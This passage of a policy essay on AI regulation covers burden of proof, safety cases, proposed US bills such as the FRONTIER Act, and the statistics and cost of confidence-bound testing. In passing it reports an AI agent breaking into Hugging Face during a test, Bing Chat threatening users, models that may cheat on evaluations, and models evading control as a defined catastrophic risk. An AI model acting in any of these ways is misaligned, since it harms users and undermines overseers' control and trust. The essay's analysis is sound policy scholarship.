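OpenAI later went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. Capability measurements would determine when a company had to make a safety argument, and whether it could proceed would depend on that argument.

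OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company computes them with internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

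### Who decides what counts as strong

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has defined "strong", and the developer often judges its own case. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so a flexible standard like this one depends on trusting the company. He reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic partly concedes the point, acknowledging that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

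Barrett and colleagues note that engineering standards in older industries, such as those for car electronics and aircraft software, can define how rigorous safety work must be for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to work out for itself how much rigor is enough.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. So if the evidence is inconclusive, the company decides whether its own argument was good enough, which leaves the burden of proof with little force.

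David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". This is a reason to doubt safety cases that companies judge themselves, but it doesn't favour a fixed test. Robinson also said that people need to look beyond specific rules to the companies' culture. A full safety case is supposed to address that culture, which a confidence bound can't measure.

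One reply is that a vague standard can work if somebody independent applies it. Criminal courts convict people "beyond reasonable doubt" without turning that into a percentage, but the prosecutor doesn't decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make safety arguments and which arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic has a weaker form of outside review. It must bring in at least one external reviewer when a Risk Report covers a model that could greatly accelerate research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and has no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and can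 approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. But the reviewer can't block a release, and the chief executive has normally approved the report before it is reviewed.

OpenAI wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The company also wants international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common standards would help reviewers agree on what counts as strong evidence, but the developer would still win every close case unless a reviewer could reject its argument.

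### Putting a probability on the argument

A developer could also say how confident it is in its argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of the AI Security Institute's cyber template, using an existing method called Assurance 2.0. They estimated the probability that each basic component of the argument holds, then combined these estimates into a probability for the main claim.

The combined figure is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in a confidence bound. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the reliability of a weather forecaster. If 19 in 20 of a forecaster's predictions of sun turn out to be right, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one.

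A developer has some control over how confident it can be, because it chooses the claim. It might be only 70% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but 95% confident that the model has no more than a 1% chance of causing over $1 billion in damage. A regulator that asked for 95% confidence without specifying the claim would therefore encourage developers to make weaker claims.

Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities in two ways:

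- **Product:** multiply the components' probabilities together, which assumes that they are independent.
- **Sum of doubts:** add up the chances that each component is wrong. This is more cautious and doesn't need the components to be independent.

They worked with a fragment of the safety case that had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component under either method. If the developer is only 95% confident in each one, its confidence in the claim drops to 70% under the product method and 65% under the sum of doubts. An argument with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

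A developer who is 99.3% confident should expect to be wrong about once in 140 such judgements. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach this level of confidence, especially in judgements about the future. A weather forecaster can check their confidence against thousands of past days, but nobody has a comparable record of frontier AI deployments.

A safety argument is stronger with backups. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being right, and either would be enough to show that the model is safe, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. However, arguments about the same model often depend on the same tests. If there is a 5% chance that the testers failed to draw out the model's abilities, and both arguments would fail in that case, the combined confidence can't exceed 95%.

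Someone also has to estimate the component probabilities. Human experts' estimates are subjective and hard to reproduce, so Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts in a variant of the Delphi method. In a typical Delphi exercise, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. With language models, an outsider could rerun the exercise and read the reasoning. The result could still be wrong in the same way every time, since models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

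Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case because it shows the developer which doubts matter most. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each one is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want outsiders to look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

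### Error bars inside a safety case

A safety case can need ordinary error bars too. The worked example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* compares a risk score of 0.18 with a limit of 0.25 but gives no interval, so a reader can't tell whether the gap of 0.07 is larger than the uncertainty in the score.

Suppose, for illustration, that the score is simply the share of attempts in which the system did something harmful. Whether the evidence supports deployment then depends on the size of the test:

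| Harmful results | Score | 95% upper bound | Below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.29 | no |
| 18 of 100 | 0.18 | 0.255 | no |
| 36 of 200 | 0.18 | 0.23 | yes |

If the score instead combines several estimates, such as the likelihood and severity of different harms, the developer would also have to show how much the score changes when those estimates change.

A developer could include the bound in the safety case as evidence for one claim, such as that the harmful share is below 25% on these tasks. The rest of the case would argue that the tasks, the testers' methods and the limit were the right ones. A reviewer could reject the model because the bound is too high or because the rest of the argument is too weak.

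## The case for making the government prove the danger

Confidence bounds and safety cases both require the developer to show that a model is safe enough. Many people in American AI policy instead start from the view that a company may release a product unless somebody shows a good reason to stop it, so it may release a model when the evidence about it is inconclusive. For test scores, this view implies the proof-of-danger rule.

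### Release as the default

The usual precedent is ordinary software. In his April 2026 essay *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, agrees with critics of regulation that America succeeded with computers and the internet because it regulated them lightly.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of this view, which it opposes. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to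 calibrate the estimate. They don't want policymakers to act on such speculative numbers.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors demand strong evidence only for "highly committal policy". On this view, the standard of proof depends on how much a rule restricts. The government would need little evidence to require accident reports but a lot to ban a model.

### Objections to licensing

Ball mainly opposes requiring approval before release, as in a licensing system like the US Food and Drug Administration's. He doubts that a single licensing body could handle the many kinds of risk that a general-purpose technology poses. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on whoever held that power.

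The objection about scope is weaker if the law names a few dangers. A body that checked only for loss of control and for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks wouldn't have to judge everything else a model can do.

The objection about power is harder to answer, but it doesn't clearly favour having no AI law. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to halt access to two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Officials can evidently stop a model without a licensing law, and a statute could limit that power by specifying what they have to prove.

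Another objection is that a developer can't prove a negative. Even after 1,000 failed attempts at a dangerous task, the upper bound on the model's success rate is slightly above zero, and the attempts provide no information about dangers that nobody thought to test. The upper bound is a problem only if the limit is zero. If the regulator sets the limit at 5%, a developer with a safe model can meet it by running enough attempts. Untested dangers are a real problem for any rule that requires proof of safety. But a government that has to prove danger doesn't have a complete list of dangers either, and it usually knows less about the model than the developer does.

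Heavy duties of proof also favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. The effect on small firms depends on whom the law covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Critics pointed out that as computing got cheaper, the bill would cover far more than frontier models. Legislators later added a condition that training must have cost at least $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the bill and proposes regulating companies instead, for example those whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. This would exempt small firms altogether.

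Open-weight developers publish their model's parameters, so anyone can run the model and change it. A full proof of safety would have to cover versions that strangers might make later, which is far harder than testing one version behind a company's own safeguards. But waiting for proof of danger is also risky, because the government can't get the model back once thousands of people have copies.

### Where Ball accepts duties on developers

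Ball concluded in the essay that laissez-faire was unlikely to work for AI. He wrote it after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. He wants developers to be open about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the federal government to test frontier models for threats to national security. Private organisations would inspect the largest developers to check their claims about safeguards.

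The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, proposed transparency duties for frontier AI, reliance on the common law, and a three-year "learning period" that would limit other rules to avoid a patchwork of precautionary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the chief task of regulation for now.

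A developer can have a duty to produce evidence without having the burden of proof. Courts make the same distinction. A company being sued may have to hand over its internal documents, but the person suing still loses if the documents are inconclusive. For each law or bill, it helps to ask who must produce the evidence, who must persuade whom, and what happens if they fail.

### State laws and the EU's presumption

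An early version of SB 1047 required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model. A developer that tests thoroughly and gets an inconclusive result may have taken reasonable care, but it can hardly claim to have reasonable assurance.

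Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the final bill would have required developers to have a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take care caused such harm, but would have had to persuade a court, even though developers had to produce evidence in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, writing in a message quoted by Casper and colleagues that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

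California's SB 53, passed the following year, relies on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes. They don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. If a developer's tests are inconclusive, its own published framework determines what it does next, and the state can act only if it can show that the developer broke a duty.

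According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on published safety frameworks, and a consensus on this approach is emerging.

The EU's AI Act does put a burden of persuasion on developers, but the consequences of failing to meet it are less severe. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's computation limit can argue that the model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk. If it fails to persuade the European Commission, the presumption stands, and the developer can still sell the model but takes on further duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The EU's Code of Practice for meeting those duties requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so the developer never has to meet a particular confidence level.

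### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model providing more help with a weapon than is publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

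An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and bears "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A decision must follow within 30 days of the request.
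3. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must set out the facts and reasons in writing and issue a final order. This lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary as bearing the burden of justifying the order. This is formally correct, but the Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing. The bill's definitions don't cover "adequate evidence", which leaves the standard of proof open. In court, the developer has to show that the order was unreasonable.

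The time limits probably protect developers better than the stated burden of proof does. If the evidence stays inconclusive, a preliminary judgement can keep a model off the market for up to 45 days. To keep it off longer, the Secretary must make a written finding, and then another every 90 days.

A capability test alone might not be enough for such a finding. Suppose a model completes 18 of 20 realistic hacking tasks. The lower bound on its success rate is about 72%, well above a 20% threshold. The Secretary would still have to connect this ability to a present or impending disaster, for instance by showing that attackers have access to the model and that existing defences wouldn't stop them. That requires a kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to use directly for deployment decisions.

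The bill allows for error bars. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published. Those methods could include a confidence level, though the clause doesn't require one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company was showing the draft to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

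Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would have to test their models, publish reports and undergo regular review by independent evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department couldn't shut the model down itself, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending the model.

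The two bills have similar thresholds for harm, but the FRONTIER Act lets the government restrict a model first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government convinces a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an interest in who bears the burden of proof, since the law would regulate it and the U.S. government had halted its models a few months earlier. The draft also contrasts with Anthropic's recommendation to the industry that developers of the most dangerous models make a strong argument that those models are safe. As reported, the draft wouldn't let the government stop a model merely because that argument was weak.

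In its *Advanced AI Framework*, which a company spokesperson named as the basis for the bill, Anthropic (2026) had offered lawmakers a wider range of options. In one of them, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer didn't complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
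- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could choose "cabined discretion", which would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. They could also require the agency to go through the courts.

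The first three violations concern missing or inadequate evidence. Under this option, a developer that refused an evaluator proper access could lose the right to release its next model, even if nobody had shown that any model was dangerous. A developer that cooperated fully would keep that right if the results were inconclusive.

### Rival bills in Congress

Some other bills would require developers to prove more. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were debating a "duty of care" in September 2026. The Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. It would probably be easier for a developer to prove that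 it had taken reasonable steps than that its model was safe, for the same reason that reasonable care is easier to show than reasonable assurance.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to disclose information about their systems first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

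The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

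| Law or bill | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade whom | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Developer, through a safety plan | Attorney general must persuade a court | No damages |
| SB 53 | Developer, through published reports | State must show that the developer broke a duty | Model stays available |
| EU AI Act, above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developer | Developer must persuade the Commission | Extra duties apply, but sales can continue |
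| FRONTIER Act | Developer and outside verifier | Commerce Secretary must justify the order | Any provisional order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer and outside evaluator | Commerce Department must persuade a judge | Model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer, through incident reports | Homeland Security decides, after consulting other officials | System keeps running |

Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and their terms may change. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new version would override only less strict state laws and add audits for AI systems that help build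 new models.

### Waiting for proof of harm

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. Much of that evidence belongs to AI companies, which have little reason to publish anything that might justify a restriction. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the episode.

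The available evidence is also skewed towards dangers that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. If the flights are treated as nine independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is high, at 28%. But the lower bound is zero, so a rule that required proof of danger from the flight record alone would have allowed the tenth launch.

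Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation before. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 on similar grounds, and challenge readers to tell the quotations apart. They also report that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. They propose that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and list 15 policies for doing so.

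One weakness of the historical comparison is that tobacco and fossil fuels are both cases where the danger turned out to be real. To judge how well early warnings work, one would also have to count the feared technologies that proved harmless. An author's industry ties also don't show that an argument is wrong, though they are a reason to check it carefully.

Making the government prove danger doesn't have to mean waiting in ignorance. Ball would require disclosure now, and Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and evaluations, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no specific role. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require proof of a risk of disaster, not proof that one has already happened. The two sides are therefore fairly close on gathering evidence. Casper and colleagues make a strong case for forcing companies to disclose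 what they know, but that case doesn't by itself show that a model should stay off the market until its developer proves it safe.

Disclosure doesn't solve the Challenger problem, though. If a disaster is rare and has never happened, the government may be unable to prove the risk exists even after a company publishes everything it knows. For such dangers, who bears the burden of proof matters as much after disclosure as before.

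### Whether audits can separate evidence from the burden of proof

Independent audits are meant to give the government evidence it couldn't easily gather itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. An official could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.

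A power to demand better tests could remove much of the advantage that a developer gets from testing too little, even if the government keeps the burden of proof. With only 20 attempts, as in the earlier example, the government usually can't prove that a model with a true success rate of 30% exceeds a 20% limit. With 100 attempts, it needs 28 successes to prove this at 95% confidence, and the model falls short of that number only about 30% of the time.

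An evaluation works only if the evaluator is willing to report bad news. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Its draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result, but this wouldn't stop an evaluator from going easy on a client to get hired again.

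The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to raise doubts. However, the penalty comes late, because somebody first has to discover that the verifier was wrong.

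The bill also lets verifiers find problems that the government has little power to fix. Verifiers assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might conclude that they aren't, but that no disaster is imminent. The developer would then have to describe its planned fixes, get the verifier's opinion on them and report to the government, but the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that under the bill the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier.

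Auditors also need methods that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law rely on methods that don't yet exist. Anthropic likewise concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluators yet.

So an auditor with full access may still have to report that it can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, that report would leave the government without a case, and the model would stay available. Under a rule that required proof of safety, the model would stay restricted.

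## How many tests a confidence bound requires and what they cost

An auditor who can run more attempts is less likely to get an inconclusive result. The number of attempts a confidence bound requires depends mainly on how low the threshold is and how far below it the model's true success rate lies.

### The rule of three

The calculation that gave 59 questions for xAI's 5% limit, if the system answered none of them, works for any limit. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

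(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper on studies in which nothing went wrong.

Each tenfold cut in the limit therefore requires ten times as many attempts:

| Limit on the success rate | Attempts needed if the model never succeeds | Attempts needed for a model at half the limit to have an 80% chance of passing |
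|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 361 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,941 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 194,000 |

The last column matters to developers because a safe model may still succeed occasionally. With 299 attempts and a 1% limit, a model fails the test if it succeeds even once. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit.

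The developer can improve its chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows some successes. With 1,941 attempts, the model can succeed up to 12 times and still pass, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% does so about 82% of the time. A model right at the 1% limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the extra attempts help only models that are below the limit. A developer whose model is far below the limit can show this with a short test, but one whose model is only slightly below it must run a long test or accept a high risk of needless restriction.

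### Why repeating a task adds little

Few test suites have 1,941 different tasks, so testers usually run each task several times. Runs of the same task aren't independent. A model that fails a hacking exercise because it doesn't know a certain technique will probably fail it again.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. The correlation is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all runs of a task have the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent runs that would provide as much information.

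For 50 tasks run 10 times each with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 91 independent attempts. If the model never succeeds, treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its success rate, while using 91 attempts gives 3.2%. More repeats barely help, because at this correlation 50 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent attempts.

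Kaur cautions that this correction is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate. The correction is unnecessary if the regulator cares only about those 50 tasks, but the tasks usually represent a much larger set of things an attacker might try.

The correlation can be high. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation is roughly two-thirds. METR runs each task six times, and at that correlation, six runs give about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts.

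Results on unsolved mathematics problems show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and three more in some of its attempts. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

Published results don't always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate of harmful ones from the published figures.

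A low limit therefore requires many different tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents use a computer's command line, has 89 tasks. If a test of dangerous capabilities had the same number, and repeating a task always gave the same result, even a model that failed every task would have an upper bound of 3.3% on its success rate. The test could therefore never show that a model was below a 1% limit.

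### What existing test suites can establish

Kaur compared eight widely used safety suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, enough to support a 1% limit if the model produces nothing harmful. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench's 520 prompts.

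The suites do worse at comparing two models. If a new model's harm rate is 0.5% and the old one's was 1%, the suites would detect the improvement only 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed these harm rates, and the suites don't all measure the same thing, since one tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish, but doesn't rank the suites by quality.

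The shortage extends beyond public suites. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) treats the question as a one-sided test in which the developer has to prove safety. The paper applies exact tests to published evaluation data and finds that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities rested on too few attempts to support the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

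Kaur argues that no benchmark of practical size is enough for very rare harms. The argument compares a harm rate of *p* with a rate half as large. If *n* independent attempts produce no harm, the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower are multiplied by about *e*<sup>−*np*/2</sup>. If testers can run at most 100,000 attempts, a clean result can halve those odds only when *p* is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Reducing the odds a hundredfold requires *p* to be at least about 9 in 100,000.

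Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 attempts, which suits short prompts much better than tests in which an agent works for hours. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical danger is this rare. If one is, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

### The price of long tests

A prompt with a short answer costs almost nothing, but many dangerous capabilities involve long work with tools. The best public prices come from agent tests in coding, research and mathematics:

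- *Video2World* (2026) asks coding agents to build interactive simulations from videos. GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per task. Running nine methods on all 222 tasks took about $9,700 and 1,044 hours of agent time.
- Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that one task in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, cost anywhere from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it.
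- Epoch AI allowed $300 and 72 hours for each attempt at an unsolved mathematics problem. One attempt at each of 68 problems cost roughly $20,000.
- *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 research papers, at about $9,500, or $475 per paper.

At these prices, the clean results that a confidence bound requires would cost:

| Price per attempt | 5% limit (59 attempts) | 1% limit (299) | 0.1% limit (2,995) |
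|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $350 | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| $32 | $1,900 | $9,600 | $96,000 |
| $300 | $18,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| $475 | $28,000 | $142,000 | $1.4 million |

The table leaves out the cost of writing the tasks and checking the results. It also shows only the shortest possible tests, and testing a model at half the limit would take more than six times as many attempts. Clean results are expensive to collect because a failing agent often works until its budget runs out. In Epoch AI's benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra spent $218 and $247 on the two problems it solved, and every other attempt used its full budget.

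The bound also applies only to the budget tested. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied agent setups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. Failure at $300 per attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can spend $1,500 would also fail.

Money probably isn't the main obstacle for a large developer at a 1% limit. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $142,000 is a small addition. Outside auditors have less to spend. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents independently, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once across nine benchmarks. Running each test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

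Time is harder to reduce. METR says that its usual 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, since agents can work in parallel. In practice, they take at least one to two weeks, because systems break, testers have to restart runs, and people must then check whether the model cheated. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Researchers have found ways to make agent tests cheaper, but these methods suit rankings better than thresholds. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and left the ranking of agents almost unchanged. But when the surrounding software changed, predictions of the agents' actual scores, which a threshold depends on, became much worse. A danger test that almost every model fails may also have no tasks of medium difficulty to keep.

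*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting an agent's result before it finishes. On ordinary benchmarks, this largely preserved the agents' scores. In a test with a 1% limit and 299 attempts, however, a model that should have failed the test would pass if the method wrongly predicted that its only successful attempt would fail.

### Trials with human participants

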